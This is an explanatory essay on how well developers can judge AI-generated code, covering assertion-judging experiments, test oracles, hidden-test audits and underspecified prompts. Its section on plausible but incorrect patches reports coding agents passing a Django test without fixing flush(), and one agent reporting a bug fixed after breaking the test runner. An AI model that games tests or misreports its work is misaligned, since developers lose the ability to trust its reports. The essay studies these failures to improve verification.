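Looking right is weaker evidence that code is correct when a language model wrote it. The model builds code from likely tokens, so the code is likely to have conventional names and familiar phrasing whether or not it does what the developer wanted. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), which compares human and AI code, describes generated code as often compact and regular and advises reviewers not to focus only on excessive complexity. Willison warns that generated code "will usually look fantastic", and that its good names and convincing comments can lull readers into a false sense of security.

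In the eye-tracking study, 11 of the 28 participants praised the style and readability of Copilot's code, and some rated it above human code. But the researchers had selected that code for its faults, and it included a zoo program that gave a lion feathers.

Tidiness can be stronger evidence that code is correct when a person wrote it than when an assistant generated it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of correct functions written by people look tidy, and 60% of faulty ones do. A correct function is then 1.5 times as likely to look tidy as a faulty one. Statisticians call this figure a *likelihood ratio*, and it measures how strongly an observation favours one possibility over another. If 98% of correct generated functions look tidy, and 95% of faulty ones do, the ratio is only 1.03. A ratio of 1 would mean that tidiness gave no information about correctness.

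The polish of AI code may also affect how closely people read it. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) draws on engineering blogs and Reddit discussions to propose a theory of code review. In this theory, "surface plausibility", the clean and idiomatic look of AI code, makes reviewers read less thoroughly and so find fewer faults, while scepticism towards AI code can compensate by making them read more closely. The paper leaves the theory for others to test. Its evidence is what practitioners write in public, which may differ from what they do, and the theory concerns the review of finished changes. The eye-tracking result fits the theory, though, since participants who knew that Copilot had written the code fixed more of the faults.

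Surface features can help distinguish correct code from faulty code. *Revisiting Unnaturalness for Automated Program Repair* (2024) describes a way to rank proposed bug repairs by how much each one changes the code's improbability under a language model. This measure was more accurate than the best existing tools at separating correct repairs from faulty ones that passed the tests. However, it relies on exact token probabilities, which a person can't perceive at a glance.

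Untidy code is also still a useful warning. Participants in the eye-tracking study complained of the same code repeated for every button and of loops that no manager would accept. Code like that deserves a closer look whoever wrote it, but a neat appearance is very little reason to trust generated code.

### Judging generated assertions

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) tested how well people can tell correct generated logic from incorrect. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition is false. Some researchers have proposed that developers could review a few assertions about a function's result instead of the whole function. This would make checking easier only if developers could recognise a bad assertion.

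The experiment had 86 participants, two thirds of them professional developers. Each judged ten assertions that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had written about short Python functions, and could assume that the functions were correct. Each of the 26 functions had one correct assertion and one incorrect one, which would raise an error for at least one correct result.

Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions as correct, but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5, regardless of whether the assertion was correct or whether they had judged it correctly. The researchers found no evidence that people with more experience of programming or of assertions did better.

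The most lopsided case was a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. With shorter names, the incorrect assertion was:

```python
assert result == sorted([x for x in a if x in b and result.count(x) == 1])
```

The assertion is wrong, although it seems to cover everything in the description. It sorts the elements, checks that they occur in both lists, and requires a count of 1. But it counts occurrences in the result while taking its elements from list `a`, including repeats. If `a` is `[1, 1, 2]` and `b` is `[1, 4]`, the function correctly returns `[1]`, but the assertion requires `[1, 1]` and raises an error. Only 10% of the participants who saw this assertion recognised that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct one accepted it.

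The researchers then asked ten more programmers to think aloud while judging five assertions each. Many matched clauses of the assertion against the function or its description. This works well when the assertion omits a requirement entirely, but in the example above every requirement has a clause, so programmers using this method would find nothing missing.

Participants relied at least partly on intuition in 12 of the 50 judgements, and 7 of those 12 were wrong, compared with 4 of the other 38. These numbers are small, and intuition may not have caused the errors, since participants may have relied on it mainly when an assertion was hard to judge. Participants also tended to look for a counterexample, an input for which the assertion would fail, only after they began to suspect a fault. If an assertion seemed right from the start, they had less reason to look for one.

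Timing in the main experiment is consistent with this. Participants who caught an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, and those who wrongly accepted one took 97. Both times are far longer than a glance at the cursor, so a sense-check of the same assertions is unlikely to do better.

Some of the assertions came with a comment in plain English, but even accurate comments did not significantly improve participants' judgements. Participants did worse when the comment left out one of the assertion's conditions. They judged 54% of those assertions correctly, significantly fewer than with accurate comments, compared with 63% when there was no comment. Yet they were more confident with incomplete comments than with none (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5). An incomplete comment can be accurate in what it includes, so a reader who checks it against the assertion may find no mismatch.

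### How much a good impression is worth

These results make it possible to calculate how much somebody should learn from the impression that an assertion is right. Suppose each judgement is simply "seems right" or "seems wrong". A correct assertion seems right 74% of the time. An incorrect one seems right 51% of the time, because participants recognised only 49% of them as incorrect. The likelihood ratio is

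0.74 / 0.51 ≈ 1.45

Suppose the developer knows from experience that 80% of the model's assertions are correct. Before she looks at a new one, the odds that it is correct are 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. If it seems right to her, she multiplies the odds by 1.45, which gives 5.8 to 1, or a probability of about 85%.

Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 100 assertions, 80 are correct, and about 59 of these seem right. Of the 20 incorrect ones, about 10 seem right. So she accepts about 69 assertions, of which about 59 are correct. Her check raises the share of correct assertions from 80% to about 85%, but she still accepts about half of the incorrect ones.

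| Chance of being correct before looking | After "seems right" | After "seems wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59% | 35% |
| 80% | 85% | 68% |
| 95% | 97% | 91% |

If 80% of assertions are correct, a bad impression lowers the probability that a given assertion is correct by 12 percentage points, to 68%, while a good impression raises it by only 5, to 85%. An assertion that seems wrong is still more likely to be correct than not, so the developer would do better to investigate it than to delete it.

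A second look does not justify multiplying by 1.45 again. If the developer overlooked the fault because the assertion matched what she expected, it will probably still match a minute later. O'Brien and colleagues suggest asking whether a check uses evidence from outside the exchange between the person and the tool, such as a hand calculation, a known result or a colleague's opinion. Such a check can add much more than another look because it is less likely to miss the fault for the same reason.

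The 1.45 figure averages very different cases. For the assertion about common elements, the ratio was close to 1, so a good impression was almost no evidence that the assertion was correct. For a function that checks whether three numbers are integers and one is the sum of the others, the ratio was about 3.3, because the incorrect assertion left out the integer requirement and most people noticed. Only a dozen or so people judged each assertion, so the individual ratios are rough.

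The ratio of 1.45 also comes from judgments of assertions, so it can't be applied directly to whole programs. A function has more places where a fault can go unnoticed, and Kaufman and Murali expect the difficulties to be worse with more complex code. But a single assertion can pack a lot of logic into one line, and ordinary code may be easier to follow. The participants were also judging unfamiliar functions that somebody else had specified, while a developer at work may know exactly what she wants. The ratio for her own code could therefore be higher or lower. The calculation does show that being right about most correct code is not enough, because the impression that code is right is informative only to the extent that faulty code doesn't produce it.

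### What better models change

One might object that the limits of "it seems right" matter less as models improve. If code that seems right is nearly always correct, a developer who accepts it will seldom go wrong, and a longer check would mostly waste her time.

The objection is largely correct about the risk of accepting any one piece of code. With the ratio from the assertion experiment, 15% of the code the developer accepts is faulty when the model is right 80% of the time, and 3.5% when it is right 95% of the time. But almost all of this improvement comes from the model being right more often. At 95%, her sense-check reduces the share of faulty code only from 5% to 3.5%, so her good record is weak evidence that she can spot faults.

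The total number of faulty functions can rise even as the share that are faulty falls. A developer who accepted 20 functions a week at the higher fault rate would let in about 3 faulty ones. If a better model led her to accept 200 a week at the lower rate, she would let in 7.

Improvement in the models could also change the ratio. If training mainly removes conspicuous faults, such as invented functions and crashes, the remaining faults will be those that look most like correct code, and the impression that code is right will be weaker evidence than before. This is plausible, but the assertion experiment can't confirm it because it used only older models.

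A model's average accuracy may be a poor guide to whether a particular function is correct. A model that handles 95% of ordinary requests correctly may do much worse when the answer depends on a rule missing from the prompt, and its code will look just as tidy when it is wrong.

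## What running the code and passing tests add

When the payroll developer runs her function, she gets evidence that doesn't depend on how tidy the code looks. How much she learns depends on what she runs and what she compares the results with. The possible checks can be roughly ordered by how many faults they rule out, and the more thorough ones usually take longer.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open | Fits into a live session? |
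|---|---|---|---|
| It compiles | The text is a valid program | Whether any result is right | Yes, within seconds |
| It type-checks | Each operation receives the kind of data it expects | Whether the values are right | Yes, often while the developer types |
| It runs on one input | One result, on one machine | Every other input | Yes, if she has an input to hand |
| It passes tests | The expected results on the tested inputs | Untested inputs, and whether the expected results are right | Yes for small, fast tests, but some large suites take hours |
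| It passes independent tests | The same, with expected results that don't come from the code's author | Untested inputs, and requirements that the tester also missed | Usually only if the tests already exist |
| It provably meets a specification | The specified behaviour on every input that the specification covers | Whether the specification is right, and whether the proof's assumptions hold | Sometimes, for a small function |

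### From compiling to a first run

A compiler for a language such as Java rejects a program that uses an undefined name. Python raises an error for an undefined name only when it runs that line, so an invented function call in a rarely used branch can go unnoticed for months. For *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026), researchers had language models redo changes people had made to open-source projects. Some of the generated code used undefined names and didn't compile, so the researchers couldn't start the tests. Coding agents usually compile and run their code before returning it, which spares the developer many of these errors.

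Other changes in the same study compiled but were incomplete, because the bug needed corrections in several places and the model had made only some of them. A compiler or type checker can't report a missing correction, and both accept the expiry function with the time-zone fault.

A first run can settle a doubt in seconds if the developer knows what the result should be. The payroll developer could run her function on an ordinary week to check whether it counts the final day, but that wouldn't test how it handles public holidays. If she didn't know the correct result, she would learn little more than whether the function crashed.

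### Why passing tests can't show that code is correct

If the developer writes her check down as a test, the computer can repeat it after every change:

```python
def test_full_week():
    assert working_days(date(2026, 6, 1), date(2026, 6, 5)) == 5
```

If this test fails, either the code or the expected 5 is wrong. If it passes, she knows only that the code returns 5 for one pair of dates. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said in his *ACM Turing Lecture 1972* that testing can be very effective at showing that a program has bugs, but is "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence". One wrong result disproves the claim that a function is right for every input, but no number of right results can prove it while some inputs remain untried.

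*Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on Dijkstra's remark, points out that he knew of exceptions. If a function accepts only a finite set of inputs, a tester can prove it correct by trying them all. The payroll function comes close to allowing this. There are about 113,000 possible pay periods of up to 31 days that start within the next ten years, and a laptop could run the function on all of them in a few seconds. But the developer would still need to know which results were right.

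### Where the right answers come from

A *test oracle* is whatever a tester uses to determine the right output, and the difficulty of finding one is the *oracle problem*. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists several possible oracles: an existing test, a new test based on the requirements, another program that does the same job, and a person's judgement. Running the code more times doesn't make any of these more reliable. If the developer wrongly believes that the firm counts Christmas Day as a working day, code that makes the same mistake will pass every test she bases on that belief.

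If the firm's old payroll system still works, she can give both programs the same dates and see where their results differ, a method called differential testing. She can't tell from a difference alone which program is wrong, and some differences don't matter, such as when the programs handle a reversed pair of dates differently and no rule covers that case. But checking 30 differences by hand is much easier than checking 113,000 results.

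She can also test for consistency without knowing any of the right answers. The number of working days from 1 to 15 June plus the number from 16 to 30 June should equal the number for the whole month. With `<` in the code it doesn't, because the function drops Monday 15 June from the first half. This test would not expose the missing holidays, because the totals still add up when the function counts every holiday as a working day.

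### What 100 clean runs establish

If a developer has an oracle (a way to tell whether an output is correct), she can estimate the code's reliability from a series of successful runs, provided the inputs come from real use.

Suppose the function fails on a share p of the requests it receives in practice. If she draws n of these requests at random, the chance that all of them succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. She can then ask how large p would have to be for a clean record to be a surprise. If a surprise means a chance of 5%, then

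(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, that of 1 − p is about −p. After 100 clean runs, she can therefore say with 95% confidence that the function fails on at most about 3% of requests. If it failed more often than that, fewer than one sample in twenty would turn out clean. A bound of 1% takes 300 clean runs, and a bound of 0.1% takes 3,000.

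At a firm with 2,000 employees, a 3% bound would still allow 60 wrong pay slips a month. It limits how often the function fails, not how serious each failure is. It also applies only to the version she ran, so if she asks the assistant for a new one, she has to start her count again.

The bound depends on how she chooses the inputs. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains that in this kind of testing, each case must be as likely to come up as it is in real operation. Suppose, as an invented figure, that a quarter of real pay periods contain a public holiday. A random sample of ten periods would include at least one holiday about 94% of the time, and a sample of 100 almost certainly would. A developer who makes up ten convenient weeks in June may include none. If the function fails whenever there is a holiday, it would pass all ten tests while failing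 on a quarter of real requests, and testing 100 more weeks of the same kind would not reveal the fault. Her passes put no limit on the failure rate because she chose the dates out of habit instead of sampling them from the firm's payroll.

Hand-picked tests are better than random samples for finding a fault the developer can anticipate. If a fault affects one request in 10,000, a random sample of 100 has only about a 1% chance of including it, while a single test aimed at the right boundary finds it every time. She can also manage hand-picked tests in a live session. Sampling last year's pay periods would take a few minutes too, but only if she had access to the records and trusted the old results. For a new kind of request, there may be no records to sample.

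### Plausible but incorrect patches

Researchers in automated program repair ran into these limits long before language models wrote much code. A repair system changes a faulty program until it passes a given set of tests. Researchers call a patch that passes the tests *plausible*, and call it *correct* only if the patched program does what it is meant to do.

Early systems such as GenProg searched through variants of a program for one that passed its tests. Many of the resulting patches turned out to be only plausible. Wu, Feng and colleagues report that when other researchers reran archived patches of this kind, some failed the tests they were supposed to have passed, and others passed but damaged the program. In one setup, the program under repair was the PHP interpreter, and the patched interpreter helped determine whether its own tests passed.

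In a later analysis of two repair systems, candidate patches that passed the tests but were incorrect outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. Giving the systems more candidates could even reduce the number of bugs they repaired correctly, because they stopped at an early patch that passed. A developer who keeps asking for new versions until the tests pass is following much the same procedure. Her odds are far better because a language model proposes much better candidates, but she too can stop at a version that passes the tests and is still wrong.

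*When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes a bug in Django, a framework for building websites. Django wraps the output of its commands in an object, and calling `flush()` on that object was supposed to send any waiting text onwards at once, but it had no effect. Gao asked coding agents to fix this. Agents based on one model, Qwen3-Coder, left `flush()` broken and instead made every call to `write()` flush the output.

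The patch passed Django's own test for this bug. The test writes some text, calls `flush()`, writes again, and then checks whether the underlying output has received a flush. It had received one, but only because the patch made each write trigger a flush. When Gao cleared the record of flushes after a write and then called `flush()`, the output received no flush. The patch also raised an error for outputs that allow writing but not flushing, which had worked before. Agents based on another model, Devstral, repaired `flush()` itself. Both patches passed the official test, so a developer who looked only at the test result could not have told them apart.

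Sometimes the tests don't run at all. In another of Gao's cases, an agent's edit broke a function that the test runner needed to start. Neither of the two requested checks reached its test, yet the agent reported that it had fixed the bug. A developer can easily guard against this by looking at how many tests ran as well as how many failed.

A developer can also run a new test before applying the fix. If the test fails on the old code and passes on the new code, it at least distinguishes the two. If it passes on both, it was not testing the fault.

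### When the same model writes the tests

An assistant can write tests as quickly as it writes code, but the tests may share the code's mistakes. Suppose the payroll developer asks for a test of the week from Monday 21 to Friday 25 December 2026, and her prompt still doesn't mention public holidays. The assistant will probably write the test with 5 working days as the correct answer. The function will return 5 and the test will pass, although the right answer under the firm's rules is 4.

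Wu, Feng and colleagues distinguish two ways a test can be independent of the code. First, the code's author may not have seen the test, and so could not have tailored the code to pass it. Second, the test may be based on a separate reading of the requirements. A fresh chat with the same model can provide the first kind of independence without the second, because both chats may produce the same misinterpretation of the request.

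Tests written by a model are riskier when the model can see the faulty code. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) found that models given buggy code wrote many tests that passed on the buggy version and failed on the corrected one. Such tests make a correct fix look like an error. Only about 3% of the tests written from buggy code exposed the bug.

Developers often judge a set of tests by its *coverage*, the share of the code that runs during the tests. Coverage doesn't solve this problem, because the Christmas test could run every line of the payroll function and still expect the wrong number. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) describes coverage of buggy code as a poor guide to whether generated tests will catch the bug, and warns that many evaluations avoid the issue by generating tests from code that is already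 correct.

Giving models better instructions for writing tests helps somewhat. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) gave models a description of the intended behaviour and even inputs that triggered the faults, but the resulting tests detected at most about 30% of the faults in model-written code.

At that rate, a pass is weak evidence that a function is correct. If correct code always passes and the tests catch 30% of faulty functions, the other 70% also pass, so a pass multiplies the odds that a function is correct by 1/0.7, a likelihood ratio of about 1.43. This is almost the same as the 1.45 for programmers who judged assertions by reading them, although the two experiments are too different for a close comparison. If the tests caught 95% of faulty functions, a pass would multiply the odds by 20. If 80% of the model's functions were correct to begin with,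 passing these stronger tests would raise the chance that a given function is correct to nearly 99%, compared with about 85% for the weaker tests.

Model-written tests catch real errors. In *Between the Commits*, Leith (2026) studied a 21,000-line Python tool written by Claude models under one user's instructions. The models wrote all of the code, including its 1,467 tests. The project's history contains only the finished changes, so Leith searched the session transcripts for errors that Claude had corrected along the way. The search looked for a failed test run, then an edit, then a successful run of an overlapping set of tests. A model sorted these episodes by cause, and a person checked every one it classed as an error.

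Claude generated code on 105 occasions, and on 15 of them (14.3%) it introduced an error that the tests later caught. Only four of these errors, about a quarter, were in the tool's own code. Eight were in the tests themselves. In the other three cases, Claude had changed the code correctly but failed to update a test or script that depended on it.

Whoever responds to a failing test therefore has to decide whether to change the code or the test. An agent may damage correct code if it always trusts the test, or hide a fault if it always changes the test. A developer who sees only the final report, with every test passing, can't tell whether the agent did either.

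Leith's 14.3% leaves out every fault that the tests missed, because these produce no failed run, so it is not Claude's overall error rate. The missed faults include any case where the code and its test contained the same mistake. The figure also comes from a single project, and Leith had complete transcripts for only part of the work.

In the transcripts, Claude also sometimes checked tests by breaking working code on purpose, confirming that a test then failed, and restoring the code. The payroll developer can do this in under a minute by changing `<=` to `<` and running the tests again. If they all still pass, none of them checks the final day. This technique, called mutation testing, can't reveal the missing holidays, because the function has no line about holidays to change.

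### Tests that the agent never saw

Benchmarks for coding agents use a better kind of test than most developers have during a session. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. An agent receives the issue's description and the project's code, and must write a patch that passes tests the agent can't see. People wrote these tests for the original fix, so the tests are independent of the agent's code.

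*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) examined how reliably passing these hidden tests shows that a patch is correct. Claude Opus 4.8 passed on 85.0% of the 500 tasks. A language model then audited each patch that passed by trying to write a new test that would show it was wrong. The new test counted only if the agent's patch failed it and the project's own fix passed it. After this audit, 58.2% of the tasks still had an acceptable patch.

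The difference of 26.8 percentage points is measured over all 500 tasks, although one sentence in the paper presents it as a percentage of the patches that passed. Of the 425 patches that passed the hidden tests, 134 failed the audit, so about 31.5% of the passing patches had a fault that those tests missed.

This figure could be too high because the auditors, who were supposed to disregard differences from the project's own fix that the issue allows, may have counted some of them as faults. It could also be too low because auditors can miss faults. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the researchers ran this audit. The results tables report it, but a passage in an appendix states that it was not run. A similar audit elsewhere in the study found faults in 122 of 421 passing patches (29.0%), which makes the main result more credible.

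Larger changes did much worse. On SWE-bench Pro, where the projects' own fixes change or add about 146 lines on average instead of 14, the agent's patches passed the tests on 61.2% of tasks, but only 17.4% of tasks had a patch that also passed the audit. More than two thirds of the patches that passed the tests were therefore faulty. The researchers think the tests for these tasks exercise a smaller part of the changed behaviour. Developers have reason to be more cautious about a large diff from an agent than about a small one, even when the tests pass.

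A project needs more from a patch than correct behaviour. In a March 2026 study, METR asked four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI-generated pull requests for tasks in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. The maintainers worked on three of the benchmark's projects and didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. Most of the pull requests had already passed the hidden tests.

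Maintainers don't always agree, even about good work, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these. METR scored each model relative to that rate, so a model with 34% of its patches approved would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests were not good enough to merge.

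The maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't solve the problem or broke other code. They rejected others that worked because the code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Such code would be a nuisance in the payroll program, but it wouldn't give anybody the wrong pay. METR's "half" is therefore not an estimate of how many passing patches are incorrect.

The agents had one attempt at each task and couldn't revise their work after criticism, and METR doesn't claim that they couldn't have met the maintainers' standards. A developer in a live session can ask for a better version once she notices the problem. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current models may do better. The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the benchmark's hidden tests, to see whether the tests were rejecting good work, and found that they were for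 only one of 27 issues. On this evidence, failing the tests was a much more reliable sign of a patch's quality than passing them.

Few developers have hidden tests for a function they have just asked for. They often have the project's existing tests, which colleagues wrote before the new code existed. These can show that the new code hasn't broken something that used to work, but they don't check new behaviour.

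### What a proof leaves open

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried. It requires a formal specification, written in mathematical terms. A program called a verifier then checks that the code meets the specification on every input the specification allows.

For the payroll function, the specification might define the result as the number of weekdays from the first date to the second, inclusive. If the code uses `<`, the proof fails, and the developer learns that the code leaves out the final day. If the code uses `<=`, the proof can succeed for every possible pair of dates. The function will still count Christmas Day as a working day, because the specification doesn't exclude holidays.

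A proof also depends on assumptions. For *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues used three verifiers to build specifications and proofs for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Each verifier checks a version of the code written in the verifier's own language and relies on stated assumptions about the surrounding functions. The researchers therefore had to gather other evidence, such as large numbers of test runs, that the assumptions held and that the Python code behaved like the verified version.

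Their experiments show how much the value of a proof depends on who writes the specification. In one setting, the agent knew which functions to change but had to write its own specification. The verifiers accepted its formal code on all 500 tasks, but between 7.6% and 10.2% of its patches failed the hidden tests. A valid proof therefore did not guarantee that the agent had fixed the issue.

When the agent had to write a specification on its own, it passed the hidden tests on 83.8% to 85.6% of tasks, depending on the verifier, about the same as the 85.0% it had achieved without any formal work. When the researchers gave it a correct specification, it passed on 94.0% to 96.2%. Part of this gain came from learning where to make the change, since the agent passed on 88.2% when it received only that information. On the larger tasks of SWE-bench Pro, the agent passed on 55.8% to 59.9% with a correct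 specification, slightly fewer than without one.

In a separate experiment, the agent wrote only specifications, and about 56% passed an audit by language models. The most common fault was that a specification described some functions accurately but omitted part of the behaviour that the issue required. A proof can't expose this kind of gap, because it only shows that the code meets the specification as written.

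Dijkstra thought programmers should develop a program and its proof together, because proving a finished program would only add to their work. Coding assistants often write the code before the proof. When the agent in *SWE-Proof* had to produce both a patch and a verified version, it usually edited the project's code first.

Developers could often run the verifier during a programming session. One of the three verifiers took about half a minute on the typical task, although the slowest task took just over four hours. A person has to decide whether the specification is right, and a formal specification is not necessarily easier to judge than code. Formal specifications look much like the assertions in Kaufman and Murali's experiment, where programmers recognised only about half of the incorrect ones. The payroll developer, for example, would have to notice that a precise and provable definition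 of a working day has no exception for Christmas.

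## What the developer wanted and what the prompt said

The payroll developer's function can match her one-line comment, pass its test and still produce the wrong pay. Saying that the code missed her "intent" conflates three things: what she wants the program to do, what she asked for in the prompt, and why the code takes one form rather than another. She wants a count that leaves out public holidays, but her comment asks only for the working days between two dates. There may or may not be a reason the code uses `<` rather than `<=`, and even if she knew the reason, she couldn't tell from it whether the payroll rules count the final day.

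### How requirements get left out

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines a prompt as *underspecified* if it omits essential requirements, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. The payroll comment is underspecified because a function that skips holidays and one that counts them both fit it.

*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, separates stated, implied and incidental behaviour. In the payroll comment, counting working days is stated, leaving out weekends is implied, and the choice between a loop and a formula is incidental. The holiday rule is harder to classify. To the developer it is implied, since everybody at her firm knows it, but an outside reader can't tell which calendar applies. People routinely leave out what they expect a listener to know, which is harmless as long as the listener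 does know it.

Requests can be incomplete even when a lot of money is at stake. *SWE-Clar* (2026) presents 100 test tasks based on real jobs from Upwork, a website for hiring freelancers. Each job paid at least $4,000 and began with an incomplete request. To recover the missing requirements, the researchers had a model go through the recorded conversations between client and freelancer. They chose these jobs because the requests were incomplete, so the tasks don't show how common incomplete requests are.

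Writing every requirement into the prompt takes time and can make the results worse. In tests by Yang and colleagues, models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt, but GPT-4o averaged 85.0% when the prompt contained 19. Newer models probably follow long lists better. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) also identifies 47 programming problems on which a less precise prompt consistently led to better code.

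### How the model fills the gaps

Yang and colleagues measured how often a model's defaults meet requirements that the prompt leaves out. They tested 60 plausible requirements for three tasks: explaining code, advising travellers and writing product descriptions. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for requirements about format but only 22.9% for conditional ones, such as warning travellers about the weather. None of these tasks involved writing code, so the percentages don't apply to it directly, but the payroll function fits the pattern. Nearly all functions that count working days skip weekends, while holidays matter only on certain dates and in certain places.

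A default can also change without the developer doing anything. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of the same models and found that accuracy fell by more than 20% after an update on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones.

A single model version can interpret an unclear prompt so consistently that the developer sees no sign that other readings were possible. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) gave three models descriptions of short Python tasks that were deliberately ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, and collected ten programs for each. For between 50% and 73% of the descriptions, depending on the model and the type of flaw, all ten programs behaved identically on the test inputs. In 23% to 55% of the tasks, the programs agreed on a reading that was incorrect according to the original tests.

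One of their examples didn't need any tampering. The original task asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes numbers and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote code that returns the largest number, but the task's tests expect the largest integer. For `[3, 'a', 4.5]`, the code returns 4.5 instead of the expected 3. A developer who generated ten matching versions would learn only the model's default interpretation.

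Coding agents can find requirements that the prompt leaves out by reading the rest of the project, but only if they recognise them as requirements. In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026), an agent moving an old system to new code kept the rules that the old code enforced as explicit validations. It dropped others that were implemented through optional parameters, default values and database filters, including one that blocked users from deleting certain codes.

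### Choices that nobody notices

A diff shows a developer what the code does, but not the alternatives. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) raises this worry about agents that pick a default when the choice has moral weight. The payroll function is even harder to check, because no line of code shows the choice to count holidays.

In *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues (2026) studied how well programmers knew what had been decided for them. Fourteen programmers each added two features to a system for managing academic conferences, using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for one of the features. Afterwards, without access to the code, they described the rules it followed, such as who could see which parts of a paper.

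With Claude Code, 12.1% of the rules participants described conflicted with the code, and the code contained an average of 2.57 further rules that they didn't mention. One participant wrote that unrelated users could see nothing, but those users could open the papers. Another didn't mention how the system ranked possible reviewers, and the code listed them alphabetically. The conflicts are stronger evidence than the omissions, because participants may have noticed a choice without mentioning it in the survey.

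Developers catch many misunderstandings. The agent users surveyed by Wu and colleagues stepped in mostly to correct a misunderstood task, not to stop a risky action. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to search 20,574 real sessions for moments when developers objected to what an agent had done. In 27% of the 16,118 episodes it found, the agent had misread what the developer wanted, and in 44% of these misreadings the request had left out something significant. One developer who wanted numbered pages asked for pagination and got a page that kept loading as the user scrolled.

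That mistake is obvious to anybody who opens the page. An alphabetical list of reviewers is easier to miss as a mistake because it looks fine, and if the developer doesn't object to it, the session contains no sign of the misunderstanding. These percentages therefore cover only the misunderstandings that developers noticed.

### When the developer had no view yet

Sometimes the developer hadn't decided what the code should do in a particular case. The payroll function returns zero for dates in the wrong order, but it could equally return a negative number or raise an error. The developer had never thought about it, so the code hasn't violated her intent, and she now has to decide what she wants.

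Seven participants in the study by Kasibatla and colleagues first voiced doubts about what they had built with Claude Code when the survey asked them to describe it. One realised that the plan they had approved didn't properly cover the different stages a paper goes through. Tang and colleagues also note that developers often change direction once they see what an agent has produced.

Existing code can also shape a developer's view. One of Kasibatla's participants would normally have decided against limiting the number of reviewers per paper, but accepted a limit of three because the system already had it. A payroll developer who sees the function return zero may likewise conclude that zero is fine.

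### Measuring the gap

In *DevIntent*, Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026) measured how often generated code does what the prompt asks but not what the developer wanted. They took 49 short Python problems from HumanEval+, a public benchmark, and wrote a full description of each. They removed some of the requirements from each description and turned these into hidden tests, up to three per problem. A separate *stated test* checked the requirements left in the prompt.

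Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each wrote five solutions to every shortened prompt. For each problem, the researchers calculated an Intent Violation Rate:

IVR = (solutions that pass the stated test but fail a hidden test) / (solutions that pass the stated test)

If four of the five solutions pass the stated test and three of those four fail a hidden one, the rate for that problem is 75%. The overall rate is the average across problems, excluding those where no solution passed the stated test.

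| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions that passed the stated test | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Intent Violation Rate | 54.5% | 63.5% |
| 95% confidence interval | 40.4% to 68.1% | 50.0% to 76.5% |
| Problems included | 47 | 46 |
| Every passing solution violated intent | 25 | 27 |
| No passing solution did | 20 | 15 |
| Mixed | 2 | 4 |

The confidence intervals overlap, so the study doesn't show that either model is better. The last three rows show that on nearly every problem, a model's solutions either all met the hidden requirements or each missed at least one. The two models also failed on the same problems. Wherever every passing solution from Claude violated intent, every passing solution from GPT-4.1 did too. So whether the code met the hidden requirements depended far more on the problem than on the model or on chance.

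In one problem, the shortened prompt asks for the unique elements in a list. The full description also wants them in ascending order. A natural solution is:

```python
def solution(items):
    return list(dict.fromkeys(items))
```

This function removes repeats and keeps the remaining elements in order of first appearance. The stated test uses the input `[-2, 4, 4, 6, 6]` and expects `[-2, 4, 6]`. That rules out reading "unique" as "occurring only once", but the input is already sorted, so the test can't show whether the code sorts. The hidden test uses the input `[-2, 0, 5, 3, 5, 0, 3]` and expects `[-2, 0, 3, 5]`. The function returns `[-2, 0, 5, 3]` and fails, as did every solution from either model that passed the stated test.

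Keeping the original order is reasonable. If the list held job applicants in order of arrival, for example, sorting it would be a mistake. The prompt fits both readings equally well.

Another problem asks for the prime factors of a number, again with ascending order as a hidden requirement. All ten solutions met it, because the usual method divides by the smallest possible factor first and so produces the factors in order. The models met the same unstated requirement in one problem and not the other because of how people normally write each function, so a developer who gets her factors in order can't conclude that the model inferred the requirement.

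### What the rate depends on

Even an experienced colleague could not have guessed some of the hidden requirements from the prompts. One shortened prompt asks for a function that swaps upper and lower case and leaves other characters unchanged. The hidden requirement contradicts this, because it says a string with no letters should be reversed, so `'1234'` becomes `'4321'`. In another problem, the function should sort a list in ascending order if the sum of its first and last elements is odd, and in descending order if it is even.

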